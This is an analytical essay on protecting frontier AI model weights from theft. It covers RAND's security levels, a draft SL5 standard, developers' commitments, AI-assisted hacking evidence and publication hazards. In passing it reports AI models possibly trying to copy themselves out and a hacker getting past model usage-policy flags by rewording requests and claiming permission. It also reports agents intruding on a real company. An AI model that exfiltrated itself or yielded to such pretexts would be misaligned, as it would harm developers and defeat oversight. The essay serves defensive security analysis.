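*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most ambitious attempt so far to build on RAND's levels. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The web version (SL5 Task Force, 2026) was last updated in June and has 43 controls in ten families. They add to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.

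The draft is designed to withstand RAND's OC5 operations. It focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5 on the default path.

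Under the draft, developers would train and use their most sensitive models on an air-gapped network. The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. The limit is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails, so it doesn't depend on any row's score. A limit of about 32 kilobytes per second would make a one-terabyte model take a year to copy. A thief who compressed the weights 14-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, would need 26 days.

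Such a limit would also obstruct the developer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across several sites may become infeasible, because large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted physical media. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They cover more than RAND's grid does, including research secrets, sabotage, and AI models that might try to copy themselves out, which they treat as a kind of insider threat.

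### What the developers have committed to

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated documents on managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, and the documents describe attackers in different ways.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. An earlier version of the policy defined the security part of ASL-3 as high protection against non-state attackers who try to steal the weights. On RAND's scale, these attackers include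 OC1, OC2 and the gangs in OC3. It is unclear how far "non-state attackers" covers employees.

The industry recommendations go further. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly in line with SL4 once models can either automate the work of large research teams or replace the rare experts who develop novel weapons. For automated research, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and against thieves backed by "top-tier states". SL4 falls short of that last aim, because a top-priority operation by such a state is OC5. Anthropic itself plans to fund research into security against the best-resourced attackers, but does not promise to reach a particular level by a given date.

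*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why Anthropic no longer makes some of these promises alone. The company argues that they make sense only if competitors match them, since it could otherwise fall behind. The recommended level also depends on politics, because developers bound by a credible shared safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

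Anthropic has since postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the company's model weights better, and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Neither report gives a RAND level for the new clusters, so they can't be placed on the scale.

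The available comparison for Google DeepMind and OpenAI is older. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised both companies' 2025 documents, which they may have revised since. DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, which Nevo pointed out would not stop crime syndicates or insiders. He found no concrete security measures in OpenAI's commitments for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo quotes only one threshold per company, so either might have planned stronger security for other dangers.

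| Commitment | Attackers included | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plan, July 2026 | OC1, OC2 and the gangs in OC3 | No commitment for OC4 or OC5 |
| Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at the higher thresholds, July 2026 | Up to OC4, with insiders up to the chief executive for automated research | OC5, if SL4 is the measure |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, for mass-casualty risks | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 (including insiders), OC4 and OC5 |
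| OpenAI, 2025, for biological and chemical terrorism | None specified, according to Nevo | Not specified |

### Fixed levels or a company's own threat model

General security frameworks, including NIST's, have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND chose fixed levels because, it argues, organisations left to themselves can reach very different ideas of what robust security means. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but the theft of a dangerous model would harm other people.

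Shared levels let outsiders compare developers and hold them to their promises. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could make companies' security duties stricter as models become more capable, and cites SL1 to SL5 as a possible scale. Vaguer promises are harder to check. A developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) promised measures based on RAND's report that would make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors and "eventually state-level actors". The developer gave no level or date, and the reviewers scored it 0 percent for quantitative security thresholds.

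One objection to levels is that a single number can hide a weak row. Suppose a company has strong defences for 28 of the 29 rows that count at SL3, but has forgotten a backup copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. A gang may still have about the same chance of finding the copy as at an average company, which is 40 to 60 percent. RAND also warns that investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another. A company's security is therefore limited by its weakest row, and averaging the results would overstate it.

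Another objection is that a fixed list can distract a company from its own threats. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends general NIST baselines for protecting weights instead of levels tied to attacker classes. Anthropic has also moved from fixed levels towards requiring developers to argue that their models are safe, because it can't yet specify in advance which protections will be enough. It acknowledges the drawback that two developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, which is the problem RAND wanted levels to solve.

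RAND answers both objections by saying that its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are meant to inform a security team's decisions, and the best set-up for a particular company may differ. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights is similarly "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It estimates what protection would be needed against a given attacker and leaves others to decide which attacker to defend against.

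This is a fair answer to a security team that reads the whole report, but weaker when a company policy or a law cites only "SL4". Officials may then treat the list as a requirement, including measures that were added because of a single score of 2. The levels work better as a starting point that companies can depart from with reasons. A developer that leaves out a listed measure should be able to name the attacks it was meant to stop and show what stops them instead.

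## Revising scores as attackers improve

RAND's scores describe 2024, and attackers have gained new tools since then. RAND's later report on algorithmic insights came out on 20 July 2026, but its experts met in May 2025, so most of its judgements were already over a year old. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the assessments will need revisiting as capabilities advance. A developer that relies on either table therefore has to update it between editions. RAND's asterisks are an incomplete guide to which scores to update first, because the row for individual zero-days has none.

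### Five steps

An analyst can revise a score as follows.

1. Name the cell, by row and attacker class.
2. State the new evidence, with its date and original source.
3. Say which ingredient it changes: the attacker's skill, time, money, access or willingness.
4. Compare the target in the evidence with the target the score assumes, which for RAND is an average technology company with basic security.
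5. Give a new range, with a date, the reasons, and the finding that would change it again.

The third step raises a problem with RAND's definitions. An amateur with the time and money of an OC1 attacker might buy access to an AI model and then do the work of ten professionals. If the analyst sorts attackers by their results, this person moves to OC3 and no score changes, although OC3 now includes many more people. If the analyst sorts them by their own skill, time and money, the person stays in OC1 and the OC1 score rises.

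The second reading is more useful because a developer wants to know what an amateur with $1,000 can do this year. Under the first reading, the table would stay the same however much the tools improved.

### AI models on imitation networks

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests AI models on "cyber ranges", which are imitation company networks for the models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to finish it. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts.

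Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. A later version finished one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and a harder range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

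Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of 7 to 65 percent, and six with a rate of 26 to 88 percent, so the rise from three to six could be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

Under the first step of the procedure, the zero-day scores should not rise straight away, because the attacker in AISI's ranges already has a foothold in the network. The results therefore bear most directly on RAND's row for expanding illegitimate access, which scores 2-3-5-5-5. They are only indirect evidence about zero-days, since a model that can exploit weaknesses on a practice network may still be unable to find an unknown flaw in a product that thousands of companies use.

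### Networks that nobody is watching

The ranges had no active defenders and no security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* adds that AISI had explicitly directed the model to attack and had given it network access. (These articles and Help Net Security's cover the same test, so an analyst should count it once.)

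A simple calculation shows how much a defender could matter. Suppose that at each of the 32 steps the defenders have a chance d of noticing the intruder and throwing it out. If the model would otherwise succeed with probability r, its chance becomes

r × (1 − d)³²

| Chance of being caught at each step | Success if r = 30 percent | Success if r = 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 percent | 60 percent |
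| 1 percent | 22 percent | 43 percent |
| 5 percent | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| 10 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |

At 5 percent per step, either version of the model would get a 1 on RAND's scale. The calculation assumes every step is equally noticeable and the model doesn't try to hide, so a careful attacker would do better.

But the hypothetical company in RAND's table is weakly defended too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list intrusion detection and monitoring of key computers among the measures they add to the lowest security level, so RAND's 2024 version of that level apparently didn't require them. Of the five organisations in CISA's published red-team tests, only the water utility's defenders caught the intruders quickly. AISI's ranges therefore resemble the company in RAND's table fairly well, but not a frontier developer with a security team. The same evidence can justify raising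 a score in the general table while such a developer leaves it unchanged in its own.

### Finding flaws that nobody knows about

More direct evidence about zero-days comes from Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He listed three cases:

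- In summer 2024 an agent built on a language model found and patched a flaw in the database program SQLite during a government-run challenge.
- In spring 2025 researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days in open-source projects with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.
- Later that summer Google reported that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20.

Meserole argued that the abilities of the 2026 models followed a trend and should have surprised nobody. If he is right, the zero-day row needed a review in 2025.

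None of these cases involved an amateur. Skilled researchers set up the systems, chose the targets and checked the results. An attacker who finds a flaw must also turn it into a working exploit. That step took the professionals in the BUSBY data a median of 22 days, far longer than an OC1 operation has. A model that shortened it to a day would help amateurs as much as one that finds the flaw.

The best-documented amateur used AI differently. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), by the cybersecurity newsletter writer Uren, describes an OALABS Research report on a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker carelessly edited his résumé on the server he was attacking from. His instructions were often vague, but the model researched exposed services, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code and collected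 data.

This case is strong evidence about skill, but it probably belongs in the rows for known flaws and bad configurations, because Uren does not mention any zero-day. The number of companies the hacker tried is also unknown. His success rate would be above 20 percent if he tried fewer than 70, but 1 percent if he tried 1,400.

### Whether weak attackers can get the tools

Developers restrict what their models will do for customers, and some give only vetted security staff access to the models' strongest hacking abilities. Such limits did little to stop the hacker in the OALABS report. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and insisted that he had permission to test the target. Uren concludes that a model can't tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's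 intent.

An attacker can also avoid the developer by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily get around their safeguards.

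If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, then some time between August and November 2026 anyone could download a model with the abilities that Mythos Preview showed in April. This estimate extrapolates from an average over many tests, and open models may lag further on the hardest tasks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found the model significantly weaker than the newest closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but could not reach the hardest levels of an exploit-writing test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block it from attempting to write the exploits.

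The zero-day row depends most on exploit-writing ability, so access limits probably still give defenders some months there. They help less in the rows for known flaws, where Uren thinks ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model.

Money is a smaller obstacle. An amateur with $1,000 can't buy even the cheapest zero-day, but could buy 200 million tokens of model use at RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs.

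### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face is a real company with its own security staff, so the break-in weakens the objection that AI agents succeed only on practice networks.

The intrusion doesn't justify raising the scores for OC1 or OC2, though. The agents belonged to a frontier developer, which has models and computing power that neither class could buy. The intrusion is better evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do with similar agents, and OC3, OC4 and OC5 already score 4, 5 and 5 in the zero-day row.

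The case also fits none of RAND's columns, which all describe people who decide to attack and weigh the risks. A developer's own agents may have broad access and may not be deterred by prison. The draft SL5 standard counts AI models among possible insider threats, and a developer could similarly score its own agents in a separate column.

### New scores for the zero-day row

The next table applies the procedure to the two cells, using evidence up to August 2026. The new figures are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

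| | OC1 | OC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 score | 1 (up to 20 percent) | 2 (20 to 40 percent) |
| Ingredients that changed | Skill and time | Skill and time |
| Match with the assumed target | Fair for an average company, poor for a frontier developer | The same |
| New range | 5 to 35 percent | 25 to 65 percent |
| Best guess | 15 percent, still a 1 | 45 percent, now a 3 |
| What would raise it again | An unskilled attacker using a zero-day that a model found | An open-weight model finishing AISI's ranges |

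RAND's own row provides the best argument for a larger increase. State operations score a 5 against the same average company, so its defences are hardly what holds amateurs back. Amateurs score a 1 because they lack skill, time and money, and AI tools partly make up for these. The main reason to keep the increase small is that no case in the evidence above shows a weak attacker using a model to find and exploit a zero-day in a company's systems.

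OC2 rises more because a professional can direct the tool, recognise a false result and spend weeks on the job. Uren similarly argues that open models speed up expert users, but that attackers can't simply ask them to run a whole campaign.

The risk of theft can also grow while a score stays the same. Meserole expects automation to make it worthwhile to attack poorly defended organisations that skilled attackers used to ignore. More attacks would mean more thefts, even if each one's chance of success stayed the same.

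### Whether distillation is theft

RAND scored distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers, 1-1-2-2-3. In 2026, AI companies reported that others were distilling their models on a large scale through fake accounts. Meserole told Congress that distillation at industrial scale transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that attackers of all kinds can use the copy if the copy's maker releases it openly. His organisation's members include companies that lose customers to such copies, so their estimates of the harm deserve some caution.

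These reports change the assessment of access. A distiller needs only the answers that a developer already sells, and fake accounts get around the limit on how much each customer may request. RAND mentions that an attacker with a stolen employee login might also get around these limits by resetting the counters that enforce them.

A thief who collects a model's output to train a copy is much harder to spot if the requests are spread across many accounts. GPT-4's training data reportedly came to more than 10 terabytes, or about 2.5 trillion tokens at four bytes each. By a rough estimate, buying that much text from a model at RAND's estimated running cost would take about $12.5 million, more than an OC4 operation's whole budget. A thief who starts from an open-weight model needs far less. If a fiftieth were enough, it would cost $250,000, and 10,000 accounts could collect it in 100 days by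 requesting 50,000 tokens each per day. A single account would have to request 500 million tokens a day to collect it in the same time.

Whether the scores should rise depends on what counts as success. RAND describes extraction and distillation as giving access to the weights or a functional equivalent. But its definition of success requires progress towards stealing the weights, and distillation produces different weights. The scores could therefore differ greatly depending on which passage is applied.

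| What counts as success | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the original weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A new model about as capable in every area | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| A new model much better at one chosen task | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5 | 5 |

The middle row keeps RAND's scores but raises the upper end for states, because the reports suggest that large campaigns are practical. The bottom row's scores are high because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is cheap enough for small teams or even individuals to improve a public model.

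It is unclear how closely a distilled copy matches the original. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails the American models at writing exploits. If so, copying answers transfers some skills much better than others, and the scores in the middle row should stay low. This is weak evidence, because outsiders can't easily check how Moonshot trained the model.

The strongest reason to count distillation as theft is that the public danger can be similar, because somebody ends up with a capable model that the original developer can't monitor or switch off. But the defences are different. Guards, vetting and a physical limit on how much data leaves the building protect the weight file, not the answers that the developer sends to paying customers. A developer could reach SL5 for its weights and still have much of a model's ability copied through those answers.

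Distillation therefore belongs in its own table, or at least in a row with its own definition of success. The 2026 list of 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights keeps model extraction and omits distillation, but it covers a different asset, so it doesn't settle the question for weights.

### Rows that stay where they are

Better hacking tools affect only some of the 38 rows.

| Row | Scores in 2024 | Effect of AI hacking tools | Reason |
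|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2-3-5-5-5 | Up for OC1 and OC2 | AISI's ranges test this directly |
| Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | 3-4-4-5-5 | Up for OC1 | A model can supply the missing skill |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1-1-4-4-5 | None | An employee still has to agree |
| Armed break-in | 1-1-1-2-4 | None | It takes people who will risk prison or a shoot-out |
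| Military takeover | 1-1-1-1-2 | None | The obstacle is retaliation |

The row for evading electronic locks and cameras is harder to classify because those devices run software. An AI tool might help an attacker break into the camera system, but someone still has to physically enter the building.

### Defences that push scores down

Defenders can use the same models. Meserole says the models can help them find flaws before attackers do, write and test patches, sort through security alerts, and rewrite old programs in safer languages. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give vetted defenders early access to their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI has also started a project with the security company Trail of Bits to help the maintainers of open-source software.

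These efforts could lower the scores for state attackers. Suppose AI-assisted searches tripled the yearly chance that a zero-day becomes public, cutting its average life from the 6.9 years in the BUSBY data to 2.3. An agency that wanted to keep 50 zero-days in stock would then need about 22 new ones a year instead of seven, which at top market prices would cost about $54 million instead of $18 million. OC4's score for zero-days at scale might then fall from 4 to 3, unless the agency's own models found new flaws just as quickly.

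The gain reaches an average company only when it installs the patches. Until then, each flaw that defenders find moves, as EternalBlue did, from the zero-day rows to the row for flaws with a patch. Uren reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. A company that takes a month to install updates could therefore become easier to attack even as the software it uses gets safer. A developer that installs them within a day can lower its scores for both kinds of flaw.

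## Deciding what to publish

An analyst who makes or revises a table like this has to decide who may read it. A row that persuades a developer to vet its investors could also give a thief the idea of becoming an investor. RAND published its whole 2024 table, and the arguments for doing so are stronger for some columns than for others.

### Two ways a table could help a thief

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a skilled developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an especially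 potent idea, even one that is already public.

A feasibility table contains almost no data that an attacker could use directly, and most of its ideas are old. The main risk is an attention hazard, meaning that the table could direct attackers to the methods most likely to work. Bostrom points out that somebody who wants to do harm has countless ways to try, and that narrowing them down is a large part of the work. For example, a public debate about defending against viruses might suggest to an enemy that viruses are a better weapon than explosives. He adds that the better defenders become at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary, which makes an accurate table more hazardous than an inaccurate one.

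The other danger is that thieves learn which defences to expect. Bostrom calls the general case an enemy hazard, and compares it to a burglar who knows where the money is and when the owner will be home. RAND's lists of required defences don't describe any real company. But if a company announces that it has reached SL3, a reader can combine the announcement with the table to see which methods the company may not be prepared to stop. Nine methods, including armed break-in and planting a job candidate, score 1 for OC3, so the lists don't require an SL3 company to stop them. A company can reduce the problem by saying that it meets at least SL3, and by defending against some of the nine anyway.

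Knowing about a defence helps an attacker most when the defence depends on surprise. At the fourth of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "canary traps", copies of a secret document that are each altered slightly so that a leaked copy shows who leaked it. A thief who has read about these traps might steal two copies and compare them. Isolated networks and physical limits on outgoing data work even if the thief has read the plans. A published list can include canary traps safely enough, since spies have used them for decades, but a company shouldn't disclose which of its documents contain them.

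### Why RAND thinks a shared table is useful

RAND gives two reasons for sharing the assessment. First, some senior security experts don't know some of the methods states use, so their companies may underprepare. Second, officials need shared terms to judge developers' security promises.

The first argument depends on who learns more from publication. Bostrom suggests that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic-pulse weapons, because it relies so heavily on electronics that its adversaries would gain more from them. Publishing the methods states could use to steal weights seems to help developers more than states. A spy agency already knows that it can get an agent hired, while a developer that has never considered this may change its hiring.

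Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Without the published scores, for example, they could not have questioned RAND's count of eight methods that only states can use. A correction also helps thieves, but they need it less because they can test a method against a target. A developer planning for a state attack has few other sources of information.

### Software flaws, bird flu and model extraction

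The computer security industry has argued for decades about disclosing flaws. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued that researchers who published working instructions for attacks were helping the people who wrote destructive worms. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, defended full disclosure because software companies had often ignored flaws until somebody made them public. Many researchers now compromise by giving the vendor time to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, which searches for zero-days, normally allows 90 days.

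The compromise works for software flaws because defenders can usually fix them during the delay. Some attacks in a feasibility table have no fix, so a delay would not help defenders. A developer could not patch against bribery in ninety days, and AMD has said that it plans no mitigations for the TEE.fail attack on server memory.

Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made bird-flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. In late 2011, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing the main results of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year.

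The board had wanted the full methods to go to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need, but no system existed for deciding who qualified. An analyst who plans a private version of a feasibility table should set up the list of readers before the table is ready. The table itself looks less dangerous than the flu papers, because they described how to make the viruses, while a score of 4 for bribery doesn't explain how to bribe anyone.

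AI security research offers a closer precedent. When Carlini's team recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models, they published the technique and its cost but, at OpenAI's request, withheld the size of one model's hidden dimension. Other companies could use the paper to protect themselves, and the omitted number mattered only to people interested in that model.

### Who would learn something new

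The objection to publishing is weakest for the least and most capable classes of attacker on RAND's scale. RAND expects most security experts to recognise a majority of its attack vectors, and the ten that amateurs could use are among the most familiar. The newest of these may be prompts that make a model run an attacker's code, but RAND's examples, such as a flaw in a web application called MathGPT, were already public.

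Bostrom warns that repeating public information can still do harm, because it makes an idea more prominent. For amateurs, repetition might draw attention to the target more than to the method. A report that puts the training cost of GPT-4 at 78 million dollars and lists 38 ways to steal such a model partly encourages people to steal it. Newspapers print similar figures, so one more report probably has little effect.

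OC5 operations, and most OC4 ones, belong to institutions that developed many of these methods. Those institutions could still learn from the table what defenders believe. If a state can carry out an attack that the table scores 2 for its class, it knows that a company relying on the table is probably underprepared for that attack.

RAND's table includes a few advanced methods only because experts knew of secret cases. Publishing a row for one of these methods confirms that somebody has made it work. Bostrom notes that showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed. An author should ask the experts who described the secret cases whether the row can appear and, if so, how vaguely to word it.

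The remaining class is OC3, where a criminal gang has money and time but may know only the kinds of attack it has tried. The two methods that score 5 for OC3 are tricking employees and expanding illegitimate access, which professional hackers use constantly. A gang might be more interested to see that bribery and extortion score 4, the same as individual zero-days, though this is not entirely new to criminals either. Lapsus$, the group that stole source code from Microsoft in 2022, advertised openly for employees willing to sell access to their companies.

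An analyst can estimate how much help to defenders would make up for help to gangs. Suppose publication raises gangs' success rate by a fraction a, because they choose better routes. A share f of the companies they attack improve their defences after reading the table, and this stops a share d of the thefts that would otherwise succeed there. The number of thefts is then multiplied by

(1 + a) × (1 − f × d)

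Publication breaks even when f = a ÷ ((1 + a) × d). The table assumes that the improved defences stop 30 percent of thefts (d = 0.3).

| Rise in gangs' success rate | Share of attacked companies that must improve |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 7 percent |
| 10 percent | 30 percent |
| 30 percent | 77 percent |

Nobody has measured these quantities, but the class-by-class comparison suggests that the rise would be near the top of the table, at a few percent. Frontier developers are the most likely to act on the ratings, but there are so few of them that an author could send each one a private copy. The extra benefit of publishing therefore comes mostly from reaching smaller companies, such as firms that host other people's models, and officials and researchers who would not be on any private list.

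### What an author can hold back

Between printing everything and printing nothing, an author has at least five options, which can be combined.

| Choice | What thieves don't get | What defenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse bands | Which of several good routes is best | Some help in deciding what to fix first |
| No complete attack chains against real companies | The order of steps and one target's gaps | Little, since each developer can work out its own |
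| A delay | Everything, for a while | Time to start slow projects |
| A private version for developers and governments | The details, until somebody leaks them | Checks by outsiders |
| The method without the scores | All judgements about particular routes | A shared yardstick |

RAND's five bands are already coarse. In the OC3 column, two rows score 5, eleven score 4, six score 3, ten score 2 and nine score 1. Merging the top two bands would leave a gang unable to rank 13 of the routes. It would not affect RAND's rule for assigning defences, which depends only on whether a score is above 1. A table with just two bands would therefore have produced the same starting lists, but readers could not have tested a different cut-off, and a developer could not have told a 30 percent risk from a 90 percent one.

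A report loses the least by leaving out complete attack chains. RAND's table has none, since it scores each method separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a sequence of events, but at an invented company, "FrontierOrg", where a researcher needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. They retell the story at each security level. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, the researcher receives only a summary, through a channel that logs the transfer. Readers can see what an attacker would gain from her account in each case, without learning any real company's weaknesses.

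Delaying publication is harmful when defences take years to build, because a company that first learns of a threat from the published table will start building its defences later. The same team advises companies that may need its third level or higher within several years to start preparing their buildings, staff vetting and suppliers early.

Keeping a version private may only delay its release. If 200 people at developers and agencies receive it, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Even in the private version, an author should therefore omit anything that would be disastrous if leaked. A private version does have one advantage for the disputed OC4 and OC5 scores, because officials could explain a high score to readers with the right clearance.

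Publishing only the method would let every developer score itself, but would not provide the shared view of security that RAND set out to create.

An author can publish withheld scores later but can't take published ones back. At least one other website already hosts a copy of RAND's 2024 report, and trying to withdraw the report now might attract readers. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

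### The missing scores of 2026

RAND's two reports differ in what they include. The 2024 report has all 190 scores, the definition the experts used, and real cases for nearly every method. In it, RAND also thanks 18 experts by name, along with others who preferred not to be named.

The feasibility scores from the 2026 report on algorithmic insights don't appear to be public. Scoring 44 methods for each of five attacker classes would take 220 scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the full scoring results appear in Appendix D, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, and another chapter describes it correctly. None of the titles of the report's five appendices and eight tables mentions feasibility scores, and the report's web page describes no separate file of scores. RAND gives no reason, and the wrong reference could equally be the result of an editing mistake or a decision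 to leave the scores out.

Readers still get some of the results in words, such as which attacks every class can carry out. They also learn that compromising hardware on its way to the company is much harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, contacts among manufacturers or a long-term presence. A thief can therefore learn which routes are easiest without seeing the scores. But an outside analyst can't check how the team turned its experts' yes-or-no answers into scores, or repeat the kind of count that exposed the discrepancy in the 2024 report.

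The "gap scores" are missing too. They could be more sensitive than the feasibility scores because they show where a security level falls short. But the team used them to revise the levels, so the scores may apply only to an earlier draft.

RAND could fix the reference by printing the scores or by saying that it withheld them and why. Without an explanation, some readers may mistake an accidental omission for concealment, and Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable.
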